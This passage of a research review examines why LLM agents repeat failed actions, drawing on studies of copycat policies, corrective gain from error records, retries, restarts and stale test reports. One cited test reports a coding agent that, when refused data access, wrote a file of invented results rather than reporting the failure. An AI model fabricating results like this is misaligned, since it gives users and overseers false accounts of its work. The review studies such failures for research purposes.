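The 1 is the probability that a demonstrator opens the left box when the prize is on the left, and the 0 is the probability that the demonstrator opens it when the prize is on the right. The inference is correct, and the model correctly predicts that the demonstrator will find the prize.

Now the model has to choose for itself, without knowing where the prize is. Half the demonstrators opened the left box and half opened the right, so it picks at random and gets "left". If it treats this choice like a demonstrator's, it concludes by the same calculation that the prize is certainly on the left, although there is a 50% chance that it will find a frog there. If it had picked "right", it would have been just as certain that the prize was on the right.

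The solution is to treat the choice as an intervention, which means an action set from outside, with no link to the position of the prize. Statisticians write this as do(left). The model picks "left" with the same probability q wherever the prize is, so q replaces both the 1 and the 0:

P(prize left | do(left)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

The choice now tells the model nothing about the prize, so the model has to open the box to find out. What it sees inside still counts as evidence, as usual.

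Opening the box ends the confusion here, but when outcomes are noisy the false belief can survive. Ortega and colleagues also modelled a bandit with five arms, in which the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. A demonstrator would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best arm, while an empty pull is only a third as likely if it is. A model that counts both facts ends up with twice the odds on arm 3 after a loss. With those probabilities, its belief that arm 3 is the best one develops as follows:

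| Pulls of arm 3, all without a payout | Own choices treated as evidence | Own choices treated as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

In the simulation, the model that treated its choices as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it pulled that arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although the arm paid out only five times. The model that treated its choices as interventions moved to the best arm in all three runs.

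Gemma2 2B behaved much like the middle column, becoming more confident in a poor button the more often it appeared. This doesn't show that it made this inference, because simply copying repeated text would have the same effect, and Ortega and colleagues worked with explicit probability tables rather than a language model. Stating in the prompt that a random number generator had made the earlier choices could help distinguish inference from copying. A model that was drawing inferences from those choices should then ignore them, while one that was only copying might keep favoring the repeated button.

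Ortega and colleagues also describe limits to the theory. The false inference arises only when the demonstrators knew something the model can't see, and it becomes negligible when observations reveal enough about the hidden fact. An error message often provides such information, although some models become more likely to repeat a tool call after it fails.

In their training remedy, the agent acts first, and then an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what they would have done in its position. The agent learns from the expert's action, but the agent's own action stays in the history. Recorded demonstrations can't replace the live expert because they don't include responses to choices the demonstrator didn't make.

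Imitating an expert shouldn't cause the problem if the expert uses no information that the model lacks. Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2-billion-parameter model on examples of UCB's choices, and it then performed about as well as UCB. UCB bases its choices on the record alone, and the model had the same record. This result fits the theory and shows that imitation doesn't have to produce an agent that repeats itself.

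### Copycat policies

Imitation can also lead to repetition when the demonstrator has no information that the imitator lacks. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, give the example of a car that learns to drive from recordings of an expert. The expert brakes throughout a red light and accelerates when it turns green. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action predicts every moment of this recording correctly except the one when the light changes. It scores very well in training, but on the road it keeps braking after the light turns green.

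Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem and expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the learner can work out the previous action from its input. This mistake differs from the one with the boxes because the driver in training sees the traffic light and could learn to respond to it, but repeating the last action is an easier way to predict the expert's recorded actions.

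The experiments used six simulated robots, controlled by small networks that saw the two latest observations. If a network had learned to copy its past actions, those actions should predict its next one better than the expert's past actions predict the expert's next one. This was true for all six robots, and performance tended to be worse where the difference was larger. Some of the networks that controlled a running robot never got it moving. Even so, for five of the six robots, networks that saw both observations scored higher than those that saw only the latest one, so removing the earlier observation would have done more harm than good.

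To fix this, they trained the network against a second one, which was trained to recover the previous action from the first network's internal signals. The first network learned to remove whatever the second could recover, except information that also helped predict the next action. For a two-legged walker, this raised the average score from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert.

Schmied and colleagues cite this work when they attribute frequency bias to pre-training, but the analogy is unproven for LLM agents. The second condition clearly holds, since an agent's record includes its previous actions. The first would require long runs of similar actions in the training text, and nobody has shown that these exist. The robot networks also learned a single task from scratch, whereas a language model learns from many kinds of text and then gets further training. One could test the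 analogy by training otherwise identical language models on more and less repetitive demonstrations and comparing their frequency bias. The difference between Gemma2 2B and 27B already suggests that predictive training alone doesn't determine how strong the bias is.

### Removing past experiments from the prompt

Chemists and biologists face something like a bandit problem when they have too many combinations to test and a limited number of experiments. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave such problems to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. In one of seven datasets, the model had to find the best of 1,728 combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction. It could test up to 50 combinations, proposing five at a time and receiving their recorded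 yields.

Repeating an experiment gains nothing here, so Akke and colleagues measured how closely each new proposal resembled the earlier ones. With thinking switched on, the models stayed closer to their past experiments than every statistical method in the comparison except one, which changes just one component of the best result so far. Akke and colleagues call this context-stickiness. Exploring was mentioned in 92% of the models' reasoning texts, but the strength of the stated intent to explore was unrelated to how new the proposals were.

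To test whether the list of past results caused this, they started with an agent that had both the list and a statistical tool. The tool learned from all the results and could suggest candidates that looked promising or uncertain. They then removed the list from the prompt but kept the tool, so the agent could still benefit from the data without reading the individual experiments.

The agent without the list chose uncertain candidates more often, about as often as a standard statistical method that explores by random sampling. Its proposals also more closely matched its stated intention to explore. When Akke and colleagues removed the list, they also switched off a filter that let the agent exclude candidates, so they tested the two changes separately on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing the list made the proposals more novel whether or not the filter was on, while removing only the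 filter made little difference.

More exploration didn't reliably improve results. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best statistical method scores 1, these two models scored between 0.66 and 0.86 with the list and the filter (95% confidence interval). Removing both changed this by between −0.06 and +0.02. When real chemical names were replaced with unrelated words, the change was between −0.02 and +0.05. The effect varied between datasets. Removing the list may help where wide exploration is useful and hurt where the best candidates are close together. The correlation was consistent with this, but seven datasets were too few to confirm it.

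Telling the models to explore did not significantly improve any of the three measures of novelty. In every round, Akke and colleagues included a sentence asking the models to consider all candidates and to reduce uncertainty. They tried only one wording, so a better one might work.

Context-stickiness is more like greediness than like the copycat problem. A copycat driver ignores new information such as the traffic light, whereas these models updated more strongly on new results than an ideal statistical learner would. They seem to have searched near the results in their context because they gave those results too much weight.

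Removing the list shortened the prompt and removed both the individual results and the agent's own choices, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered. Some repeated choices were also unrelated to the list. In the chemical reaction above, GPT-5.4 chose the best ligand in 6% of its selections when it saw the real names and in 49% when the names were replaced with unrelated words. It preferred a better-known ligand, which it chose 63% of the time with the real names and 12% with the unrelated words. Deleting the history wouldn't remove this preference, because the model has it before the first experiment.

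## Recording a failed tool call can make its repetition more likely

A model that sees the record of a failed tool call has a reason to try something else, but it can also copy the call from the record. Gumaan compared these two influences in six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In all six, recording the failure made the model more likely to repeat the call.

### Corrective gain

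The main test environment, ToolShed, is a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Its failed calls are damaged versions of correct ones, such as `find_contact(contact_name='Dana Bergmann')`, where the argument should be called `name`. The corrective gain is the logarithm of such a call's probability before the attempt enters the history, minus the logarithm once the attempt and its error message are there:

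G = ln P(call | no attempt) − ln P(call | attempt and error)

A positive gain means the record makes a repeat less likely, as the harness builder wants, while a negative gain means it makes a repeat more likely. Gain is measured in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.72.

The average gain in ToolShed was −17.4 nats per call, or −1.03 nats per token, so the record multiplied the probability of a typical token by about 2.8 (e^1.03). Over a ten-token call, that compounds to a factor of roughly 30,000, which would raise a call's probability from one in a million to about 3%, or from one in 100,000 to about 30%. Because a call can remain unlikely even after a very large relative increase, we can't tell from the gain alone how often an agent would repeat itself.

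Gumaan therefore added two other measures. The first, the normalised repeat probability, is the failed call's share of the total probability of four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. It rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average. The second is the percentage of items on which greedy decoding would reproduce the failed call token for token. It rose from 0% before the attempt to 19% afterwards.

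| Model | Repeat probability before | After | Exact greedy repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

Two of the six models never repeated the failed call exactly, although it became much more likely in both. The correct call also became more likely after the failure, by 4.3 nats, because it shares most of its tokens with the failed one. But the failed call gained about 13 nats more.

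### Copying outweighs the error message

To find out which part of the record was responsible, Gumaan used the versions in which a neutral acknowledgement or a false report of success replaced the error message. The neutral version splits the effect in two:

copying term = ln P(call | attempt and acknowledgement) − ln P(call | no attempt)

meaning term = ln P(call | attempt and error) − ln P(call | attempt and acknowledgement)

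The copying term is the effect of having the call in the history at all, and the meaning term is the further effect of recording that it failed. The middle quantity cancels when we add them, so their sum is −G, where G is the corrective gain. For the smallest model, the copying term was 21.7 nats and the meaning term was 2.2 nats, so the corrective gain was −23.9 nats.

Across the six models, copying accounted for 14.5 of the 17.4 nats, or 83%. An error message is longer than an acknowledgement, which could have distorted the split, but padding the acknowledgement to the same length did not shrink the copying term.

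The meaning term should have been negative, but in ToolShed it was slightly positive. Gumaan suggests that the error message added to the problem by naming the tool and the argument again. The effect is clearer when the report of failure is compared with a false report of success. A repeat was more likely after the report of failure in three models and less likely only in the smallest model, with no clear difference in two.

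The second environment, CodeRepair, gave three of the models short Python programs with one error each, and the Python interpreter's real output. Here the error report made the faulty program slightly less likely, but copying typically had an effect about 60 times stronger. The average gain was −73.6 nats. Programs are much longer than tool calls, and the effect per token was about the same size as in ToolShed.

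Within a model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model because that model copied less. A line fitted through all six models would put the effect at zero at 37.6 billion parameters. Gumaan argues against using this number, since leaving out a single model moves it to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion.

### Rewording, forbidding and removing the call

Cutting the error message to a bare category made no measurable difference to the probability of a repeat, and neither did adding a hint that named the correct argument. This is consistent with copying being the main problem. Quoting the failed call inside the error message, as Python's error reports often do, roughly doubled the probability of a repeat. A second identical failure multiplied it by about 28.

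An instruction not to repeat a failed call also had no measurable effect on the probability of repeating it. Gumaan attributes this to the difficulty of forbidding something by naming it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction never quotes the failed call.

A prohibition may also fail because it is too weak. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer and an instruction not to use that word. The model still used the word in 5% of samples when the word had been unlikely without the instruction, and in 44% when it had been very likely. Naming the word sometimes backfired, as the instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model disobeyed, compared with 13% of those where it obeyed. But in most failures the instruction lowered the word's probability, just not by enough. If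 tool calls behave the same way, a prohibition will be weakest against a call that the history has already made likely.

Small models can still obey prohibitions in easier conditions. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had models play the word game Taboo in Italian, where the player describes a word without using certain related words. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model followed the rules in 34% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words and in 91% when it did. When the program blocked the words during decoding, the figure was 98.5%.

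Gumaan tested a similar block on tool calls. The harness stores each failed call as a sequence of tokens. When the model has written all but the last token of a stored sequence, the harness sets the probability of that last token to zero. Blocking the first token instead would also rule out the corrected call, which often begins the same way.

Another remedy replaces the failed call with a short description that the harness generates from its own error code. For example, the description might say that an attempt with `find_contact` failed because the tool didn't recognise an argument name. This removed 76% of the effect in ToolShed. Under greedy decoding, exact repeats disappeared in five models and fell to 2% in the sixth. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from leaving out the call's text. The diagnosis may still help the model choose a better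 call, but this test doesn't measure that.

### The remedies in a running agent

Gumaan constructed the failures used in these measurements. To test the remedies on an agent's own mistakes, he ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 24 ToolShed tasks with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task.

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in repetition |
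|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept them, with a "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted the call and error | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept them, and blocked the exact call | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and the block | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failure produced by far the most repetition because it restored the context in which the agent had made the mistake. Under greedy decoding, the same context leads to the same call. The result is close to the maximum of 80%, which is the score for making the same failed call five times, since the first call is not a repeat. Sampling would add some variation, but less at a low temperature.

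The agent repeated its failed calls far less often when the harness kept the record than when it deleted it, even though results on the constructed items had suggested the opposite. This is probably because the constructed mistakes were never the model's first choice, so copying could make them much more likely. An agent's own failed call was already its first choice, and adding almost anything to the context may be enough to change that. A negative corrective gain on constructed mistakes is therefore no reason to delete the record of an agent's own mistakes.

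The changes that reduced repetition did not clearly increase the share of tasks solved. Only the instruction clearly increased it, by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 33), and its effect on repetition was too uncertain to explain the gain. The model was also too weak to benefit much from fewer repeats, as 18% of its actions were ordinary sentences instead of tool calls.

In one run, the agent made the same faulty `write_file` call five times. When the harness blocked the call, the agent tried again with pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The new call was not an exact repeat, but it made the same mistake.

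### Larger models and different kinds of error

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and computed the corrective gain for most of them. The gain averaged 0.45 nats per token for a group of smaller models and 0.52 for a group of larger ones. A gain of 0.5 makes repeating a ten-token call about 150 times less likely. In about 12% of items, however, the record of the failed call made a repeat more likely.

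The larger models reacted to a failure record in the opposite way from Gumaan's models, but size may not be the only reason. In many of Woo and colleagues' items, the failed call was the right one to make and failed because of a temporary fault. Such a call probably starts out likely, so its probability can fall a long way, whereas Gumaan's damaged calls started out unlikely. Running both sets of items on the same models would show how much of the difference comes from the items.

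When the fault is temporary, a positive gain is not even desirable, because the agent should make the same call again. Woo and colleagues distinguish four kinds of error by what the agent should do next:

| Error | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The service is briefly unavailable | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | A required value is empty | Call again with a corrected value |
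| Unrecoverable | The agent lacks permission | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the situation |

Their first experiment used 60 invented scenarios with tools that only read data, such as flight status or parcel tracking. With the error left in the tool's result, five of the six main models repeated the call after a transient error in at most 37% of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. All five stopped correctly after unrecoverable errors. Llama-3.1-8B instead repeated the call in 98% of transient cases but stopped in only 2% of unrecoverable ones.

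Woo and colleagues then varied how the model learned of the failure. They could add one sentence of guidance, for example that the failure was temporary and the same call should now succeed. They could also delete the failed exchange and describe it in a note at the end of the user's message, including the call, its arguments and the error. These are the shares of correct next actions for two of the models:

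| How the model learned of the failure | Qwen3-8B, transient | Qwen3-8B, unrecoverable | Llama-3.1-8B, transient | Llama-3.1-8B, unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the tool's result | 0% | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| The same, with guidance | 8% | 100% | 98% | 10% |
| Note in the user's message | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with guidance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Moving the error into a note made Qwen3-8B retry every time, but without guidance it also retried in many cases where it should have stopped. Adding guidance fixed this for Qwen3-8B but had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which never stopped even when told "Do not call any tool again". The Llama model stopped in 59 of 60 cases when the failed exchange stayed in the history and a new user message followed it. It also stopped in 41 cases after two of its own failed exchanges and in 58 after three. More failures in the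 history made this model less likely to call the tool again, whereas repeated failures made Gumaan's small models more likely to do so.

The second experiment compared two ways of delivering the same note. One deleted the failed exchange, as before, and the other kept it and put the note in a new user message. Keeping the exchange gave 4 to 5 percentage points more correct actions overall, but the difference was close to zero without two Llama models that had trouble stopping after unrecoverable errors when the exchange was deleted. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, stopped after 95% of these errors when given the ordinary error message, 2% when the exchange was deleted, and 100% when it was kept.

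On histories from real coding sessions, one model's actions were correct 58% of the time when the exchange was kept and 46% when it was deleted. For a second model, the figures were 56% and 51%, a difference that could easily be chance. With stricter scoring, the first model's difference fell to about 7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the note itself helped was much stronger, as both models gained 34 points over the ordinary error message.

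The note presents the agent's call in a user's message, so these results are relevant to the question of authorship. But the note also changes the wording and order of the messages, and Woo and colleagues did not test these changes separately. Their results show that a failure's place in the conversation can matter a great deal, but not that the stated author is the reason.

They also made the method that keeps the failed exchange part of the software that runs the model, where it had to recognise errors by itself. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, it raised success after visible errors by 14 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. It did no better because it recognised too few errors, giving the right guidance for only 30% of them. Guidance from a program that knew the exact kind of error raised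 success by another 17 to 19 points. On another benchmark, with longer tasks, the method had no measurable effect.

In a small test, a data service refused a coding agent access in some runs. The agent reported the problem in all 12 of these runs when it used the method. Without it, the agent wrote a file of invented results in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B.

### When repeating is right but risky

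A harness that blocks every repeat of a failed call would also block retries after transient errors, when retrying is the right response. Some models already give up too soon without such a block. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), a test in which tools fail at random 15% of the time, frontier models often retried a failed call, but GPT-OSS 20B never retried immediately. According to the paper, smaller models mistake a random failure for evidence that the call was wrong, so they abandon a correct approach and restart their search.

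Retrying is riskier when a call changes something. A payment request can time out even though the payment went through, and a second request would charge the customer twice. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested six frontier models on this kind of failure. When the change had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the models almost always checked before acting, and they duplicated the change in 0.5% of cases. But when the original request took effect late, they duplicated the change in 56% of cases. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before trying again made a duplicate.

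In these cases, the model can't tell from the history whether the change went through, because the timeout looks the same either way. Woo and colleagues recommend advising a retry only when the call just reads data or is safe to repeat.

### Keeping failures in view

Some developers deliberately leave failures in the history. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes this practice at Manus, which builds a general-purpose agent. Ji argues that keeping a failed action and its result in the history makes the model less likely to try something similar, and that hiding the failure removes the evidence the model needs to adapt. Leaving the history unchanged also saves money, because cached input cost a tenth of the normal price with the Claude Sonnet model Ji cites.

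This report is based on experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it fits the positive corrective gain in larger models. Ji also warns that a long series of similar actions can lead an agent to continue the pattern. Manus counters this by slightly varying the wording and format of the record.

A model can avoid repeating a failed call and still do worse because the failure is in its history. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, interrupted runs of the household game ALFWorld and inserted either failed actions that left the game unchanged or, for comparison, neutral turns of the same length. In both cases, the agent then continued from the same state with the same number of actions left.

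Inserting one failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, while inserting one neutral turn lowered it by 0.9 to 2.3. Three failures lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8 points, and three neutral turns by 5.6 to 5.9. Failures did more damage in every comparison, so their content matters. But three neutral turns caused about two thirds as much loss as three failures, which suggests that much of the loss came from the added length or the interruption itself.

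Success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points when Wang and colleagues deleted one failure from the history and by 13.6 to 20.0 points when they deleted two, although the two figures come from different sets of runs. Deletion changes both the content and the length of the history, so these gains combine the two effects. They don't contradict Gumaan's result, since an agent can repeat itself more often after a deletion in one setting and still solve more tasks in another. The decoding method and the number of remaining steps could both make a difference.

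The cause of the failure also matters. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) interrupted tasks with temporary faults unrelated to the agent's choices. After an early fault, Qwen3 30B finished 112 of 120 tasks correctly when it started again and 91 of 120 when it continued with an error notice. Like Gumaan's agent, it used greedy decoding, so returning to the original context would tend to repeat the same choices. Those choices were likely to succeed here because the original context had not caused the failure and the model could solve these tasks reliably.

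Training can also keep failures out of the history. Wang and colleagues rewarded models for the share of their tool calls that ran without an error, in addition to the usual reward for solving the task. For Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, this cut failures from 8.7% to 2.8% of the history and raised success from 31% to 41%. Some of that improvement probably came from the model learning to make better calls, which would help even if old failures didn't affect later decisions.

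## Retrying a task with the failed attempt still in view

After an agent fails a task, the harness can let it retry with the failed attempt still in context, or give it a clean restart without that attempt. Deleting a single failed call made Gumaan's small agent repeat that call more often. A clean restart removes much more, including the assumptions that led to the call and anything useful the agent had learned.

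### A model of contaminated retries

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, treats a task as a chain of T steps that must all succeed. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀. If that attempt fails, it stays in the context, and each step of every later attempt fails with a higher probability ε₁. The chances of completing the first attempt and any later one are

p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ

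The agent fails overall only if the first attempt and all the later ones fail, so its chance of success within K attempts is

P(K) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

Suppose an agent doing a hypothetical 20-step task has an error rate of 2% per step in a clean context and 14.2% when a failed attempt is still in view. Its first attempt succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), and a retry with the failed attempt in view succeeds about 5% of the time (0.858²⁰). The chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is about 68%, compared with 89% if the second starts clean. To reach a 95% chance of success, the agent needs 3 attempts with clean restarts and 41 without them.

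Yang concludes that clearing the context before a retry always helps. This follows because, in Yang's model, a failed attempt left in the context can only raise the error rate. The model doesn't cover an agent that learns from its first attempt that a file is missing and looks elsewhere on the second.

Yang also derives an ideal number of steps per attempt for a fixed total of tool calls, but this result doesn't follow from the model. Shorter attempts are more likely to succeed, and the agent can make more of them with the same total, so single-step attempts are always best under the formula.

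### The fit to SWE-bench Verified

For real data, Yang used the coding agent Verdent's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests that decide whether a fix works. According to Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, the agent resolved 76.1% of the issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had the same 76.1% chance, three attempts would resolve 1 − 0.239³ = 98.6%.

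Yang attributes the gap of 17.4 percentage points to contamination. Solving the formula for p₁ gives later attempts an 11.3% chance of success. If each attempt has eight steps, the error rate per step rises from 3.4% to 23.9%, a ratio of 7.1. The number of steps has little effect on this ratio, which would be about 7.8 with 50 steps.

The model reproduces the 81.2% almost exactly, but this is not evidence for the model, because Yang calculated p₁ from that figure and there was no other result to predict.

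It is also unclear whether the failed attempts were in the context. Yang describes the data as "consecutive attempts, same context", but Verdent's report mentions only "up to three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and doesn't explain what the agent could see of the earlier ones. The later attempts may have been clean restarts. Gumaan cites Yang's fit as evidence that attempts within one run are not independent, but Gumaan's own measurements are better evidence.

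### Hard tasks fail more than once

Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same kind of gap without any contamination. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 50% of the time on the other half, with all attempts independent. Its average success rate is 75%. If every task had that rate, three attempts would solve 1 − 0.25³ = 98.4% of the tasks. With this mix, three attempts solve 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5³) = 93.75%, because every task that needs a second attempt comes from the harder half.

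This could explain all of Verdent's gap. Suppose an agent always solved 69.3% of the issues, had a 50% chance on each attempt of solving another 13.6%, and never solved the remaining 17.1%. It would score 76.1% on the first attempt and 81.2% within three, even if every retry started clean. These shares are invented to match the two results, as Yang's p₁ was, and the two results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

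For USEagent and OpenHands, two other coding agents whose retries did start fresh, the assumption of equal chances overestimates success within five attempts by 37 and 35 points. Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty, which the model leaves out, but attributes Verdent's smaller gap entirely to contamination.

Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, provides a closer comparison, with four separate runs of OpenHands and GPT-5 on each of the 500 issues. Huang used these runs to estimate what happens when the harness restores the original prompt and files after each failure and tries again:

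| Attempts allowed | Issues resolved | Expected if all issues were equally hard | Cost of each additional resolved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 59.7% | $0.70 |
| 2 | 66.1% | 83.8% | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | 93.5% | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 97.4% | $10.14 |

At three attempts the shortfall is 25 points, larger than Verdent's, even though no run could see an earlier run. If we applied Yang's method to these figures, with the same eight steps, we would infer that a failure makes errors 3.8 times as frequent.

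Task difficulty strongly influences outcomes in other coding data too. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and harness. It measured how often attempts at the same task share an outcome, on a scale where 1 means they always do and 0 means they agree no more than attempts at different tasks. The four combinations scored between 0.71 and 0.82.

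### The same task with and without the failure

Contamination may still be real, but success rates over repeated attempts can't establish it. Cheng and colleagues ran an edited-history test, which can detect contamination, and found that wrong solutions in the context made most of the open models less accurate.

One of the tasks Cheng and colleagues used was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Qwen3-32B solved 78% of the selected puzzles with no wrong solution in its context, 43% with one and 25% with two. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so they could measure how close two solutions were by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. Solutions the models wrote with a wrong one in context were closer to it than solutions they wrote without seeing it. In a separate test, GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it repeatedly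 revised its own previous answer, while a majority vote over independent answers became more accurate as the number of answers grew.

Keeping a failed attempt in view may be better when the agent acts in an outside environment, because a failed action there can reveal something new, while a wrong solution to a puzzle contains little that the model couldn't work out for itself. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 40 tasks for a simulated robot arm, each with a hidden trap that defeats the obvious approach. In one, a card is too thin for the arm to pick up from above, so the agent has to slide it to the edge of a board and grip the part that sticks out. On 34 of the tasks, the harness reset the scene after a failure and either let the agent continue with its full history or started a new agent without it.

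Agents that kept their history consistently succeeded more often within three attempts than new agents did. Across all 40 tasks, GPT-6 Astra with its history went from 50% success on the first attempt to 87% within three, and Claude Opus 5.5 went from 48% to 83%. Those rises include the benefit of having more attempts, so the comparison with new agents matters. The design also favours history, since a new agent will tend to fall into the same trap.

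A harness can compromise by replacing the failed attempt with a note about what went wrong. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, compared three such methods with retries that carried nothing over, giving the agent up to six attempts. All three methods helped in some combinations of model and environment and hurt in others. These are the shares of shopping tasks solved in WebShop:

| Carried over to the next attempt | GPT-5.4 nano | GLM-4.7-FlashX |
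|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | 50% |
| A reflection on each failure | 55% | 46% |
| A running "cheat sheet" | 45% | 39% |

The reflections improved GPT-5.4 nano's results and the cheat sheet worsened GLM-4.7-FlashX's, both by too much to attribute to chance. The first attempt was the same in every row, so harder tasks can't explain these differences.

Bai and colleagues also varied how often GPT-4o-mini saw its reflections in 134 ALFWorld games. It solved 75% of the games when it never saw them, 76% when it always did, and 81% when the harness showed them before a random three quarters of the retries. Always showing the reflections barely changed the total because the agent solved 15 games that it otherwise failed, but failed 13 that it otherwise solved. A reflection can evidently lead an agent to the right correction or commit it to a wrong diagnosis.

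### Restarting a run that seems to be failing

Some harnesses restart an agent before it has finished, when a monitor predicts failure. This can stop an agent from building on its mistakes, but it can also interrupt a run that was going to succeed. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, write the change in the success rate as

gain = (1 − q) × τ × p − q × φ × (1 − p)

Here q is the chance that the current run would succeed, and p is the chance that a new one would succeed with the remaining budget. The monitor stops a share τ of the runs that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed. The first term counts the failures that restarting turns into successes, and the second counts the successes that restarting loses.

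Suppose q is 50%, τ is 90% and φ is 10%, so the monitor is right 90% of the time. If a new run succeeds 80% of the time, restarting raises success by 35 points. If a new run never succeeds, restarting lowers success by 5 points, because it discards some runs that would have succeeded and rescues none that would have failed.

Jain and Vedam also tested a fresh context directly, in a study of 194 runs on 19 issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. This test used four of the issues, with 20 ordinary runs and 20 in which the harness could intervene. Three malformed tool calls in a row would normally end a run. When the harness intervened, it instead discarded the conversation, kept the edited files, and gave the agent the original issue and a short list of changed files.

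Malformed calls ended 90% of the ordinary runs and none of the runs with a fresh context. But all 20 fresh-context runs reached the limit of 60 model calls without solving their issue, while one ordinary run solved its issue. The fresh-context runs also cost 57% more on average.

The agent had solved these four issues in only one of 20 earlier runs with the same limit, so there was little chance of seeing a benefit from a fresh context. With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 15. The intervention also left any wrong edits in the files, where they could still mislead the agent.

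Old edits can also be worth keeping. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of restart on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.6-27B, which resolved 66.6% of the issues without interruption. It resolved 66.8% when restarted from scratch after an alarm, and 71.8% when given a fresh context and the old edits as an unverified option it could inspect, apply or ignore.

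Much of the difference came from false alarms, where the monitor stopped a run that would have succeeded. In those cases, a restart from nothing failed 27.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the old edits were available. Wang and colleagues didn't pass on a written summary because they had noticed that summaries drew the new run back into the old reasoning. Their result fits the idea that an agent can benefit from its earlier work without rereading how it got there. But the restarted runs also received a new budget, and total token use rose by 44%, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of removing the history.

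Restarts do worse when the old and new runs have to share a budget. Srinivasan and colleagues used recorded runs to estimate the effect of stopping an agent after 20,000 tokens and restarting from scratch. In 216 of 224 combinations of setting, budget and stopping threshold, letting the first run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost. At 20,000 tokens, none of their methods could predict better than chance which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. If a bad attempt can't be identified from its early record, restarting mostly replaces it with one that is no more promising and has fewer tokens left.

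### Test reports that no longer match the code

Once an agent has fixed a bug, its history may still contain a test report about code that no longer exists. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, examined what happens when a model takes such a report as current. They used 27 short Python tasks, each with a wrong and a correct version of the program. The model received the correct version with one of several kinds of report and could either revise the program or leave it alone. With five runs per task, each figure below is out of 135:

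| Report supplied with the correct program | Programs broken by Qwen2.5-14B | Programs broken by Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Current test results | 4 | 5 |
| Failures of the wrong version, presented as current | 34 | 12 |
| Neutral text with the same number of characters | 17 | 2 |
| A note that no results were available | 10 | 0 |

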